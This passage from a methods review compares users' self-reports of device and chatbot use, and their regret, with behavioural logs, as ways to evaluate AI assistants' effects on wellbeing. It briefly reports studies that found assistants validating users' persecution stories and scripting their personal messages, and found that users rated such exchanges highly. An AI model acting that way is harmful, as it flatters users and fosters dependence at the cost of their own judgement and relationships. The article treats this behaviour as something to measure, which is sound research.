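# Self-reported regret and logged behaviour as tests of wellbeing evaluations of AI assistants

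## What users report, what logs record, and what an evaluation claims

A wellbeing evaluation of an AI assistant is a procedure for judging whether the assistant leaves its users better or worse off. AI assistants, also called chatbots, are general conversational systems in public use, such as ChatGPT and Claude. A companion chatbot is one built for a relationship with its user. Evidence about users comes from self-reports and logs. A self-report is anything a person says about their own behaviour, feelings or judgements, whether in a survey, a diary or a reply to a prompt. A log is a record that a device or service makes during use, such as session times, apps opened or the text of a conversation. Studies of phones and social media have repeatedly found that self-reports and logs disagree, and many evaluations of assistants rely on self-reports.

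### Amount, judgement and effect

Ruth, a hypothetical user, tells a researcher that she chats with an assistant "about twenty minutes a day". Her log for the same week shows fifty minutes a day. When she and the researcher review the week, she regrets one four-minute conversation, in which she had the assistant write a difficult message to her sister.

Ruth's report and the logs give different figures for how much she used the assistant, and the thirty-minute difference is her report-log gap. Her judgement of that use is a separate matter, and she is content with nearly all of it. Neither her minutes nor her regret is enough to establish how the use affected her wellbeing, because the effect is the difference between the week she had and the week she would have had without the assistant. She might regret almost nothing and still have grown lonelier, or regret the message and be better off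 for having sent it.

The gap concerns the amount alone. Ruth can be thirty minutes out and perfectly right about the message to her sister.

Even the amount of use recorded in a log depends on how sessions are counted. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026), a week-long study of 21 social media users, counted a session from when an app came to the foreground until the user closed it or switched away. By that rule, if a user checks her email while the assistant is writing, one conversation becomes two sessions.

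### How researchers collect reports and logs

The cheapest instrument is a retrospective survey, which asks people to look back over a week or a month and give a figure or a rating. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) compare people's estimates of their media use with logs in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*. They explain that estimating is hard because people recall frequent behaviour badly when it is mixed in with everything else they do, and media use consists largely of very short interactions. They argue that a survey captures what respondents believe they do.

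The way people summarise past feelings can also distort their ratings. *A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback* (Leertouwer, Cramer and colleagues, 2021) splits a retrospective rating into two operations: a person retrieves some experiences from memory, then combines them into a summary. Experiments suggest that people largely ignore how long an experience lasted, a bias called duration neglect, so a long unpleasant episode may count for little more than a short one of equal intensity. Under one proposal, the peak-end rule, people instead average the most intense moment and the last one. Suppose Ruth's annoyance in five conversations, scored out of ten, is 1, 1, 7, 1 and 3. The plain average is 2.6, but the peak-end summary is (7 + 3) / 2 = 5. The evidence for the rule comes from studies of painful surgery and hands held in ice water, so applying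 it to a week of chats is a guess.

Such a summary is still useful. Leertouwer and colleagues point out that people decide whether to seek help or abandon a treatment based on how they remember events. An evaluator who wants to know whether Ruth will keep using the assistant may need her skewed summary more than an accurate average.

Diary studies shorten the period people have to recall. Participants record or rate their activity at set times, usually once a day, so they have less time to forget, though they must still summarise the day. In a variant, the day reconstruction method, participants divide the previous day into episodes and rate each one.

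Experience sampling shortens the period further by asking people brief questions during or just after everyday activity, often at random moments. Random prompts rarely coincide with rare events, and people tend not to answer during the moments that matter most, such as a panic attack, an example from Leertouwer and colleagues. Some participants also report on something other than the moment they were asked about. Stone, Schneider and Smyth (2022), in *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, describe a small study in which 68% of participants with minimal training said they had rated the moment just before the call, compared with 98% after fuller training. The period also affects how people interpret a question. When researchers asked about anger over the past year, people thought of rare, intense episodes, but when the question covered the past week, they thought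 of mundane ones. A monthly rating and a momentary rating with the same wording may therefore differ without either being wrong.

Device logs record when an app was open, and they can also be used to time survey questions. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, an Android app detected each exit from one of twelve monitored apps and sent a notification linking to a short survey about that session. A cooldown kept the notifications from piling up. The Android app collected nothing from inside the monitored apps, so the log could show that a participant had left Instagram after six minutes, but not what was on the screen or why she had opened it. Parry and colleagues list other faults: some trackers count background activity as active use, coverage has gaps, and people may behave differently when they know they are being tracked. Ruth's fifty minutes is too high if her assistant stayed open while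 she cooked, and too low if she also uses it on a work laptop that wasn't logged.

Conversation logs also record the text of the messages. Researchers often obtain them by data donation, in which users download their own records from a service and share all or part of them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented personas, and 237 of them supplied chat histories containing 464,687 messages. These histories came from about a fifth of the sample, and people who share their chats may differ from people who refuse. A conversation log would contain the message that Ruth's assistant wrote, but not her intention before she opened the app or her sister's reply.

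### What regret is

*Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making* gives a widely accepted definition of regret as "a comparison-based emotion of self-blame", which people feel when they realise or imagine that they would be better off if they had decided differently. The idea goes back to regret theory in economics, in which a decision-maker compares the outcome of the chosen option with that of a rejected one, and feels regret if the chosen outcome is worse or rejoicing if it is better.

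Regretting a conversation means comparing it with an alternative, which can be imaginary. If researchers ask a user whether she regrets a conversation but don't name an alternative, she has to supply one, such as an hour's sleep, a phone call or a message in her own words. Two users with identical evenings can then give different answers because they compared those evenings with different things.

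Regret compares what happened with what would have happened after a different choice. Low mood involves no such comparison, so Ruth may feel sad after a conversation about her father's illness and still be glad she had it. Dissatisfaction with an answer need not involve regret either. *Once bitten, twice shy* explains that decision researchers separate regret from disappointment, which compares what happened with a better outcome of the same choice. If the assistant gives Ruth a bad recipe, wishing it had given her a good one is disappointment, while wishing she had asked her sister is regret.

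An evaluator who measures regret also has to specify what the regret is about. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days and measured, among other outcomes, regret about disclosing information to the AI. A participant could score high on that measure without regretting the time spent talking to the model.

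"Problematic use" scales measure something broader than regret. Ahmed and colleagues take problematic social media use to mean compulsive, addictive patterns that lead to distress or impairment. They gave participants a problematic use scale at the start of their study and asked about regret after each session. About four fifths of the variation in regret lay between sessions of the same person, which the scale cannot represent because it gives each person a single score. Problematic use is also distinct from loneliness and from attachment to a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describe a trial, run by OpenAI with MIT, in which researchers measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and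 problematic use separately.

### What each kind of evaluation claims

User surveys test for an association between use and wellbeing. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users in two waves. Its wellbeing score was the mean of six items covering life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging, with negative feelings and loneliness reverse-scored. It measured use by asking people to recall their average daily time over the past week. A study like this would record Ruth's twenty minutes without checking the figure.

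A thumbs-up rating is evidence only that a user approved of a response at the time. Such ratings are plentiful and easy to collect, but they can mislead an evaluation of wellbeing. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found higher approval ratings for interactions with more "disempowerment potential", their term for patterns such as an assistant validating a persecution story or scripting a user's personal messages.

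The same study used a model to score transcripts. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations and found severe disempowerment potential in fewer than one in a thousand. This finding concerns the text of the conversations, and "potential" is the right word because a transcript does not show what happens to the user afterwards. Developers also have models grade new responses to difficult prompts. OpenAI added a test of this sort for emotional reliance in an October 2025 addendum to the documentation for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports emotional-reliance results for users under 18 and warns that the cases are deliberately hard and the scores do not estimate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

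Some evaluations involve no users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (2026) presents SIM-VAIL, in which a language model plays a person with a set vulnerability and intent and steers the conversation without stating its goal. The researchers then rate the chatbot's behaviour on scales from 1 to 10. The resulting claim is about how a chatbot behaves under those scripts, and there are no user reports to compare with logs. Real logs can still help check the scripts. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises evaluators to validate simulated users against real usage patterns where they can, and to check automated graders against human experts. Anthropic also acknowledged that the industry is still working towards clear standards in this area.

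Of the five designs, only trials with people estimate an effect directly. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Compared with the one-day break, the longer break reduced loneliness by about a tenth of a standard deviation but had no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing.

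In that trial, the loneliness scores came from surveys, while logs helped to establish that participants had stopped using the assistants. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites and checked each participant's ChatGPT account for messages from any device. The account check covered only ChatGPT, so it would not have detected someone using a rival's phone app. Zhao and colleagues therefore also counted participants as non-compliant if they admitted to using an assistant.

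### Three kinds of validity

Convergent validity is agreement between two measures meant to capture the same thing. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, which can mislead. If three users' logs show 25, 50 and 100 minutes and the users report 10, 20 and 40, the correlation is perfect even though each user underreports by 60%. Those reports would work well for ranking light and heavy users but would be a poor basis for advice about a daily limit. Parry and colleagues note that poor agreement does not show which measure is inaccurate, though they consider logs more trustworthy for amounts of use.

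Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts something later, such as whether a user's answers this month predict their loneliness next month. Incremental validity is how much a measure improves a prediction that already uses another measure. An accurate log can still have little incremental validity. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, logged duration added little to the prediction of regret once the model included the intention-use gap, which is the difference between the use a person intended and the use that followed. Participants reported that gap in the same short survey as their regret, which may make the gap seem more predictive than it is.

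### From devices to chatbots

The argument is that judgements about how chatbots affect wellbeing need behavioural logs because people misreport how much they use their devices. The premise is well supported. Parry and colleagues pooled dozens of studies and found only a moderate correlation between reported and logged use. But the conclusion requires two further steps.

The error in people's estimates of their phone use may not carry over to chatbots. Much phone use consists of glances that leave little to remember, whereas a person who consults an assistant has to put a request into words. But someone who opens an assistant thirty times a day may stop noticing it, as happens with phones. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports large discrepancies between what people said they used chatbots for and what their donated histories contained. This is some direct evidence of misreporting, but it concerns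 kinds of use, and a person can misdescribe those while estimating the time spent fairly accurately.

The other step in the argument is the claim that logs measure something self-reports miss, and that this bears on wellbeing. This is plausible for the amount of use. A log could replace Ruth's estimate of twenty minutes with a more accurate figure, and in a survey like that of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, the correction might change the estimated link between use and wellbeing. It would change little in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, because the main comparison is between randomly assigned groups and does not depend on anyone's estimate of their minutes. For regret, a log can locate the four-minute conversation, but only Ruth can say that she wishes she had written to her sister herself. The case for needing logs is strongest for the conversation text, which may show something Ruth never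 noticed and so could not report in any survey, such as an assistant that agreed with every complaint she made about her sister.

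## How far estimates of device use differ from logs

The main evidence that people misreport their device use is the meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues. From 12,132 search results, they kept 47 sources that had both self-reports and logs from the same people. These yielded 106 effect sizes, each comparing a self-report measure with a log. Of the 66 that compared reported use with logged use, 49 concerned phones, 13 concerned social media, and none concerned chatbots.

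### Correlations and averages

Across the 66 comparisons from 44 studies, reported and logged use correlated at r = 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42). The two measures therefore share about 14% of their variation (0.38 squared).

The correlations varied between studies far more than chance would explain. Given the spread that Parry and colleagues estimated, the correlation in a particular setting could plausibly be below 0.2 or above 0.5. They tested whether the medium, the population, the logging method or the form of the question explained the differences, and none did. Some of these tests were weak, since only six comparisons used a rating scale instead of a direct estimate. So 0.38 is an average over settings that differ for unknown reasons, and the correlation for chatbots could be well above or below it.

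The other 40 effect sizes, from 19 studies, compared logs with scales of problematic use. The correlation was lower, at 0.25, and the results varied much less between studies. These scales measure something other than time, since a person can spend four hours a day on a phone for work without any distress, so the lower correlation is not evidence of worse memory. It does mean that a high score is a poor sign of heavy use.

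Parry and colleagues also found that the average estimate was within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, which doesn't support the common claim that people generally exaggerate their screen time. The pooled ratio of reported to logged use was 1.21, but its interval ran from 0.94 to 1.54, so the data fit anything from slight underestimation to overestimation by about half. Individual errors can also cancel out in these group averages. If two people each used their phones for 60 minutes but reported 30 and 90, their average estimate would be exactly right even though each was off by 30 minutes.

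The correlation reflects how well estimates rank users, while the ratio compares average levels, so either can be good when the other is bad, as with the three users who all underreported by 60%. In an extreme case from the meta-analysis, 45 American students' estimates of their time on Twitter had a correlation of 0.87 with data from monitoring software, but the students reported an average of 73 minutes when the software logged an average of 4.

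Estimates can also be close to the logs on average but inaccurate for individuals. *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* compared estimates from 2,714 players of the game Animal Crossing with logs of their play. The average error was small (a mean of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 15.8). But each additional logged hour was associated with only about half an hour more of estimated play time, and the logs explained just 16% of the variation in the estimates.

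### How an estimate goes wrong

Suppose a researcher asks Ruth how much time per day she spent on Facebook last week. Error can enter her answer when she decides what counts, remembers it, averages it over the days, turns the result into a number, and decides whether to write that number down.

*How Well Do People Report Time Spent on Facebook?* (Ernala, Burke and colleagues, 2020) is the largest test of how accurately people answer such questions. Two of the four researchers worked at Facebook, which gave them access to its server logs. They matched the logs to a survey of 49,934 users in 15 countries, each of whom answered one of ten questions about their Facebook use. Correlations between answers and logs ranged from 0.23 to 0.42, depending on the question.

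Deciding what counts as use is hard. Ruth may or may not count reading a notification, or chatting in Facebook's separate messaging app, as Facebook use. Ordinary words can also be ambiguous. Ernala and colleagues cite a study in which 53% of respondents took "weekday" to mean Monday to Friday and 33% took it to mean all seven days.

She then has to remember her use. Short checks are hard to recall, and use that overlapped with something else, such as listening to music or half-watching television, is harder still because it has no clear beginning or end. She can't add up episodes she never noticed, so she probably relies on a general idea of her habits ("I look at it over breakfast and on the train").

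Ruth may also get her average wrong by leaving out days when she never opened the app. Ernala and colleagues suspect that infrequent users do this. When asked how many times a day they visited Facebook, people who opened it less than once a day had 58% more error than others.

People round their estimates, so the unit they answer in matters a great deal. Someone who spends 40 minutes a day on Facebook may answer "1" if asked for hours. When Ernala and colleagues asked for hours per day, the average answer was 4 hours, the logged average was 1.3, and 89% of respondents overestimated. When they asked for minutes, 52% overestimated and 48% underestimated, and the typical size of the error fell from 189 minutes to 87. Multiple-choice answers correlated even better with the logs, but 20% of respondents chose "more than 3 hours per day" when only 6% belonged there.

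Finally, Ruth may adjust her answer to fit how she sees herself or wants others to see her. People overestimate how much they exercise and underestimate how much they smoke. Most people overreported their Facebook use, which suggests that embarrassment wasn't the main influence, since it would be expected to lower their estimates. But self-image can also raise estimates. Students in an earlier focus group said they thought about Facebook "all the time", and someone who believes that about herself may honestly give a large number.

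Users erred in the other direction on the multiple-choice question about visits, where 49% answered too low and 18% too high. As a group, then, Facebook users seem to think they make fewer and longer visits than they do. Their confidence in an answer had almost no relation to its accuracy (r = −0.07), so asking them how sure they were would not have helped to identify wrong answers.

The survey's respondents spent more than twice as much time on Facebook as a random sample of its users. Heavier users made larger errors on most of the questions that asked for a number, so the errors in the survey are probably larger than the ordinary user's.

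### Newer comparisons

Later studies have looked at what people do on their phones as well as how long they use them. Wenz, Keusch and Bach (2024), in *Measuring Smartphone Use*, compared survey answers from 1,204 German smartphone users with data from a tracking app. On average, the users reported 229 minutes of use a day, while the app recorded 112. Younger people overestimated more, as did people without a high school degree.

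How closely the survey matched the logs depended on the activity. Nearly the same share of users reported using messaging services (91%) as the app detected (93%). The survey figure was far lower than the logged one for shopping (55% against 79%) and far higher for news (95% against 36%). Vanity may explain some of the news gap, but the tracker also classified activity by app name, so it counted news read inside a social media app as social media. It recorded only 15% of smartphone users browsing the web, which is hard to believe and suggests that the survey figure of 79% was more accurate.

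Wenz and colleagues also sorted the users into types, such as heavy and light users, once from the survey and once from the tracking data. The two sets of types were similar, but only 45% of individuals fell into matching types.

A small study of American students, *In my defense, only three hours on Instagram* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2025), found less error overall. Each morning for two weeks, 25 participants predicted their phone use for the coming day, estimated the previous day's use and then copied the actual figures from their phones. Total estimated and actual use did not differ significantly, but participants overestimated their use of entertainment apps by 11% and underestimated productivity apps by 17% and social apps by 9%. These errors partly offset one another, so an accurate total doesn't mean that the estimates for each type of app are accurate.

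These participants saw their real figures every day, so they had practice that ordinary survey respondents lack. That may be why their totals were accurate. The sample may also have been too small to detect a modest overall error.

### Diaries and experience sampling

If forgetting is the problem, asking sooner should help. The evidence that it does is surprisingly thin.

In *Objective, Subjective, and Accurate Reporting of Social Media Use*, Johannes, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) had 96 American students with iPhones estimate that day's social media use on five evenings. Research assistants later read the logged figures from the phones' Screen Time function. The estimates and logs correlated at 0.57, well above the pooled 0.38. But *Likes and impulsivity* found a correlation of 0.56 between self-reported usage time and logged screen time without nightly estimates. In that study, 71% of participants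 still overestimated their use, and only 12% picked the right band.

Comparing different studies in this way is risky because their samples and apps also differ. Comparing methods on the same people is fairer. *Validated assessment tools for screen media use*, a systematic review, describes a study that did this for adolescents' social media use, checking several kinds of self-report against the same tracking app. Experience sampling, which had the shortest recall period, correlated slightly less with the app (0.55) than surveys about a typical week (0.59) or the previous week (0.65).

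The same research group later used the same data to test whether self-reports and logs lead to the same conclusions about wellbeing, even if they disagree about minutes of use. If so, researchers could justifiably use self-reports, which are cheaper to collect. For *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity*, Verbeij, Pouwels and colleagues (2022) studied 159 Dutch adolescents with an average age of 14. Six times a day for three weeks, the adolescents answered prompts about how long they had used Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp in the past hour, and how happy, how satisfied with themselves and how close to their friends they felt. A tracking app recorded their use during the same hours.

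The adolescents reported about 14 minutes of use per hour, and the app recorded about 6. The correlation between the two measures was 0.44 between people and 0.30 within people, so the hours in which someone reported more use than usual only loosely matched the hours in which the app recorded more. Yet Verbeij and colleagues concluded that the two measures predicted wellbeing about equally well. This was clearly true for closeness to friends. Adolescents felt slightly closer to friends after using social media more than usual, and the effect size was 0.094 by self-report and 0.096 by log.

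The best argument against insisting on logs is that the reports were wrong by a factor of two and still led to the same conclusion about friendship as the logs. Verbeij and colleagues point out that nearly all the adolescents overestimated their use, which does little to distort comparisons between them.

The results for happiness are less reassuring. Between people, reported use had a statistically significant association of −0.242 with happiness, while logged use had a non-significant association of −0.072. A researcher with only the reports would have concluded that heavy users are less happy, although the logs showed no clear relationship. Verbeij and colleagues counted the two results as comparable because the difference between them had a p-value of 0.04, above the threshold of 0.017 they had set to allow for three tests. With 159 people, though, the lack of a significant difference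 is weak evidence that the two associations are the same.

Within people, the effects of reported and logged use on happiness did differ significantly. Reported use had essentially no effect (0.004), while logged use had a small positive one (0.058). Verbeij and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each adolescent. Based on the reports, 15% were happier after using social media more, compared with 50% based on the logs. For nine adolescents, the effect was negative in the reports and positive in the logs. The finding that experience sampling predicts about as well as a log therefore holds with some confidence for one of the three outcomes, and I doubt it for happiness.

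### Faults in the logs

Logs are not an exact measure of use, although this section has so far treated them as one. Background activity can make the logged figure too high. Verbeij and colleagues discarded 2.6% of their app records because the screen was off at the time, but they could not detect when an adolescent left Instagram open while watching television. Wenz and colleagues add that several people may share one phone.

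Other faults make the log too low. In the study of 45 American students, participants reported 145 minutes a day on Facebook and the software recorded 26, but the software ran only on their laptops and missed their phone use. Server logs cover an account on every device, but Facebook's stopped counting after 30 seconds without a click, scroll or keystroke, so they may have missed almost all of the time someone spent watching a five-minute video. Part of the apparent overestimation in the study that used Facebook's server logs could therefore be undercounting by the logs.

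Being tracked may also have changed behaviour in the study by Johannes and colleagues, because the students knew from the start that researchers would ask for their Screen Time figures. Ernala and colleagues avoided this problem by using logs from the 30 days before the survey.

Such faults make reports look somewhat less accurate than they are, but the logs would have to be very bad to explain all of the disagreement. If the errors in the log and the report are unrelated, the report's correlation with true use equals the observed correlation divided by the log's correlation with true use. If the log correlates with true use at only 0.8, the report's correlation rises from 0.38 to 0.38 / 0.8 = 0.475, which still leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained.

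In *Estimating measurement quality in digital trace data and surveys*, Cernat and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the quality of both surveys and logs without assuming that either was correct. They measured each of five kinds of smartphone use with three survey questions and two log-based measures, so they could use a statistical model to separate what the measures shared from the error in each. All the measures contained substantial error, and the logs were often, but not always, better than the surveys.

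### What error does to a wellbeing finding

Errors in self-reported use can distort the correlation between use and wellbeing if some people misreport more than others. If everyone reported double their actual minutes, the correlation would stay the same.

Put every measure on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and treat the log as correct. A report can then be split into a part that follows the log and a remainder, here called the error. With a correlation of 0.38 between report and log, the weights are 0.38 and √(1 − 0.38²) = 0.925:

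report = 0.38 × log + 0.925 × error

The correlation that a survey finds between reported use and wellbeing follows directly:

r(report, wellbeing) = 0.38 × r(log, wellbeing) + 0.925 × r(error, wellbeing)

If the error is random, it has no relation to wellbeing and the last term is zero. A true correlation of −0.20 between use and wellbeing then appears in the survey as 0.38 × −0.20 = −0.076. A researcher needs about 194 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.20 at the usual significance level, and about 1,360 for the same chance of detecting −0.076. Random error thus leads researchers to miss real effects or to think them trivial. With a large enough sample, they would detect the effects but still underestimate their size.

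Error that is related to wellbeing is worse, because it can create a correlation where none exists. Suppose unhappy people overestimate their use more than happy people do, because an evening on the phone feels longer and more wasted to them, and this error correlates with wellbeing at −0.20. Even if actual use has no relation to wellbeing, the survey will show a correlation of 0.925 × −0.20 = −0.185 between reported use and wellbeing. A larger sample doesn't remove this false correlation and makes it more likely to be statistically significant.

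| Logged use and wellbeing | Error and wellbeing | What the survey shows |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0 | −0.076 |
| 0 | −0.20 | −0.185 |
| −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.261 |
| −0.20 | +0.08 | about 0 |

At r = 0.38, the error has more than twice as much weight as the log in the survey result. In the last row, a very slight tendency for happier people to overestimate their use completely hides a real association.

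### Which kind of error occurs

The two kinds of error have different effects. Random error can only shrink an association, so it cannot explain why reported use would be more strongly related to wellbeing than logged use is. If a report is just the log plus random error, adding it to a prediction that already uses an accurate log should not improve the prediction.

By the first test, the happiness result of Verbeij and colleagues looks suspicious. The reports correlated with the logs at 0.44, so random error alone should have weakened the association with happiness from −0.072 in the logs to about −0.03 in the reports, but the reported association was −0.242. The formula gives that figure only if the error correlates with happiness at about −0.23. This is a rough calculation from 159 people, and it assumes that the logs missed no relevant use, such as social media use on a laptop.

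In *How psychosocial well-being and usage amount predict inaccuracies in retrospective estimates*, Sewall, Bear and colleagues (2020) compared people's estimates of their iPhone and social media use with Screen Time figures and examined how the inaccuracies related to depression, loneliness and life satisfaction. According to Johannes and colleagues, this study and a follow-up found larger discrepancies among people with more depression and among people with higher life satisfaction. Larger discrepancies went with lower wellbeing on one measure and higher wellbeing on the other, so a survey's bias could depend on which aspect of wellbeing it measured.

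Sewall and colleagues scored inaccuracy as an absolute difference, which treats overestimating by an hour the same as underestimating by an hour. If depressed people are more erratic, with errors in both directions, their reports are noisier but need not create a false association between use and wellbeing. Only a tendency to err in one direction does that. The better sign of such a tendency is that reported use in this study had somewhat stronger associations with wellbeing than logged use had, as Verbeij and colleagues note.

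Johannes and colleagues distinguished overestimates from underestimates, and found that students' overestimation had no clear relationship to personality, the day's mood or wellbeing. They scored accuracy as a percentage of logged use, so an error of 20 minutes counts for little on a day with 400 minutes of use and for a great deal on a day with 5. The students did overestimate systematically. The statistical model predicted that they would report 71 minutes on a day with no logged use. An error common to everybody would leave a correlation between use and wellbeing largely intact.

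With 96 participants, however, the study could reliably detect only between-person correlations of about 0.28 or larger. It could easily have missed an error correlation of −0.20, which is enough to produce the false −0.185 above.

A third factor can also link wellbeing to errors in estimated use. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* found that adolescents' accuracy varied with their sex, the platform and the number of platforms they used. *The Conceptual and Methodological Mayhem of "Screen Time"* notes that people with ADHD, dyslexia or autism may judge durations differently. If a group both misjudges time and differs in wellbeing for unrelated reasons, the survey will show an association between use and wellbeing that use did not cause. Researchers can easily adjust for age or sex, but they can adjust for a difference in time perception only if they measured it.

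Mok and Anderson (2021) applied the second test, whether reports add anything to logs, to online chess. For *The Complementary Nature of Perceived and Actual Time Spent Online*, they surveyed 131 users of Lichess, a free chess site that publishes its game logs. Players estimated how much they had played during June 2019. They also answered six questions, which covered harm to their sleep, relationships and work, as well as their sense of control, their regret and the site's overall impact on their lives. The logs recorded the timing of every move to a tenth of a second.

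The best self-reported measure explained 13.6% of the variation in these problems, the best logged measure explained 11.8%, and the two together explained 23.2%. They overlapped very little, since measures with no overlap would have explained 25.4%. Estimates that were just logged time plus noise would not produce this result, so the players' estimates contained information about their problems that the game logs lacked.

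It is less clear what that something was. The self-report was a guess about minutes played on a player's busiest day, while the log was the total for the month. The logs also left out time spent watching other people's games or chatting, which players might reasonably have included in their guesses. The problems were self-reported too, so a player who felt guilty about chess may have given high answers to both sets of questions. The logged result also has a weakness. Because the order of the two parts was random, about half the players saw charts of their actual playing time before they rated their problems, which may have influenced their ratings.

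Mok and Anderson recommend using both measures together, which seems right for predicting who feels that chess is harming them. Guilt that inflates an estimate helps with that prediction, but it biases the result if the aim is to find out whether playing more chess does the harm. Surveys of chatbot users that rely on recalled time, such as the one by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, have the same problem. An association between reported use and low wellbeing in such a survey might understate a real link or result from how unhappy people estimate their time. Without logs from at least some of the respondents, researchers can't tell whether correcting the estimates would strengthen or weaken the association.

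## Which phone and social media sessions people regret

The chess players' estimates seemed to reflect both how long they played and how they felt about playing. Researchers can measure such feelings more directly by asking people about single phone sessions and matching each answer to a log. Problematic-use scales are too coarse for this, and their scores correlate with logged time at only 0.25.

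### How a session gets its rating

Suppose Ruth opens Instagram at 11:10 pm and closes it at 11:16. A logging app records both times and prompts her to rate her regret about the session, either straight away or at a set time each day. The researcher adds her rating to the log entry, giving "Instagram, 11:10 pm, six minutes, regret 6 out of 7", and can then compare the session with hundreds of others.

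People surveyed as they close an app remember the session well but don't yet know how tired they will be the next day. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, waited until 8 pm each day to survey participants, partly because they thought people need time to compare a session with the alternatives. Their app showed participants screenshots of each session as a reminder. Ahmed and colleagues surveyed people straight after each session and discarded 42 sessions whose surveys came more than an hour late. Among the rest, the delay was almost uncorrelated with regret (−0.01).

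Neither schedule is suited to measuring regret about things left undone. Guo and colleagues cite research showing that people regret their actions more in the short term and their inactions more in the long run. A same-day survey can record regret about an hour of scrolling, but it is unlikely to record Ruth's regret about a friendship she let lapse over a year of such evenings.

Researchers leave many sessions unrated because constant surveys would tire participants. Lukoff, Yu and colleagues left at least half an hour between prompts in *What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?* (2018), and did not ask for a closing judgement on uses shorter than 15 seconds. Guo and colleagues' app waited at least ten minutes after picking one session before it could pick another. The probability of picking a session then rose steadily, reaching 100% at two hours. Both designs under-represent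 bursts of quick checks, so if Ruth regrets looking at her phone eleven times during dinner, perhaps no single rating will show it.

### Motive, feature and drift

Lukoff and colleagues logged 86,402 app uses by 45 American adults over two weeks, but collected only 2,230 ratings of how far participants felt they had spent their time on something meaningful, on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants also said whether they had used the app for a specific goal or out of habit to browse or pass the time.

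In Lukoff and colleagues' study, habitual use scored 0.68 points lower for meaningfulness than goal-directed use. After adjusting for motive, browsing social media scored 0.67 points lower than productivity, and entertainment scored 0.56 lower. The regression included type of use, motive and time of day but not session length, although Ahmed and colleagues cite the study as evidence that length does not predict how meaningful a session feels.

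People can find phone use meaningless without regretting it. A customer service worker in the study looked at his phone after arguments with customers because it kept him calm. He could rate that scrolling as meaningless and still be glad of it. Ahmed and colleagues asked about both meaningfulness and regret, and in their data the correlation between the two was only −0.18.

Lukoff and colleagues also examined whether people lose their purpose while using an app. Participants reported a specific goal in 66% of samples taken at the start of use, 51% during use and 56% at the end. The researchers interpreted this as intentions eroding during use. But each sample came from a different session, so some of the drop may have another cause. "During" samples included only people still using the app after at least 15 seconds, while start samples also included people who quickly checked the weather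 and left. If habitual sessions last longer, they will make up a larger share of the "during" samples even if nobody's purpose changes.

A single app can also contain both features people value and features they regret using. In *Reflect, not Regret* (2021), Cho, Choi and colleagues followed 29 Android users of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and KakaoTalk for a week. Their software used the screen layout to identify which feature a person was using, and showed a survey when the session ended. Participants decided whether they regretted using a feature by weighing what they had got from it against what they could have got by putting the phone down.

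Cho and colleagues describe three patterns that led to regret. Feeds of followed accounts encouraged habitual checking and soon ran out of new posts. Recommendations placed next to a useful feature, such as Instagram's suggested posts beside its search box, drew people away from what they had come to do. Short recommended videos led people to keep watching "just one more" video. A log that recorded only the app and the time spent, such as "Instagram, nine minutes", would not show any of these patterns.

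Guo and colleagues studied what people did within apps in more detail. For a week, 17 American adults ran software that sampled stretches of their phone use. Each time they opened an app during one of these stretches, the software asked why, with options including communicating, getting information, browsing social media and having no specific goal. It then took a screenshot every five seconds. In the evening, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session".

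The study collected 3,946 app sessions. For the 664 sessions on five social media apps, OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted 34,313 screenshots into activities such as messaging, searching and viewing recommended posts. Its labels matched the researchers' labels 79% of the time on a test set from those apps. Participants could delete sessions before sharing them, which was a necessary protection, but they may have deleted some of the sessions they most regretted.

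Across all apps, participants most regretted sessions they started with no specific goal, followed by sessions they started to browse social media. Within social media, they most regretted recommended content and comment threads, and least regretted messaging and searching. Session length also predicted regret, even after the researchers controlled for the participant's purpose, the app and the mix of activities.

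Surprisingly, participants regretted social media sessions more when they had set out to browse than when they had opened an app to communicate and then drifted into something else. They opened an app to communicate in 136 sessions, and in 90 of these they also did something else, usually looking at posts. Their average regret was 3.02 out of 7 when they drifted and 2.87 when they did not. It was 3.95 when they had set out to browse.

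Guo and colleagues suggest that people who send the message they came to send feel satisfied overall, even if they linger. They also distinguish regretting an outcome from regretting how one came to a decision. Ruth might enjoy every video she watched and still dislike how she ended up watching them. Their survey, like the others, used one scale for both kinds of regret.

### Intended time and actual time

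Drift can also mean staying too long. Ahmed and colleagues examined this in 1,445 social media sessions by 21 people, most of them undergraduates. Half the sessions lasted less than 1.4 minutes, and the longest lasted 149. After each session, participants rated their regret from 1 to 7. The study measured the intention-use gap by asking whether they had spent less or more time than they had intended before the session started, from 1 ("much less") to 7 ("much more").

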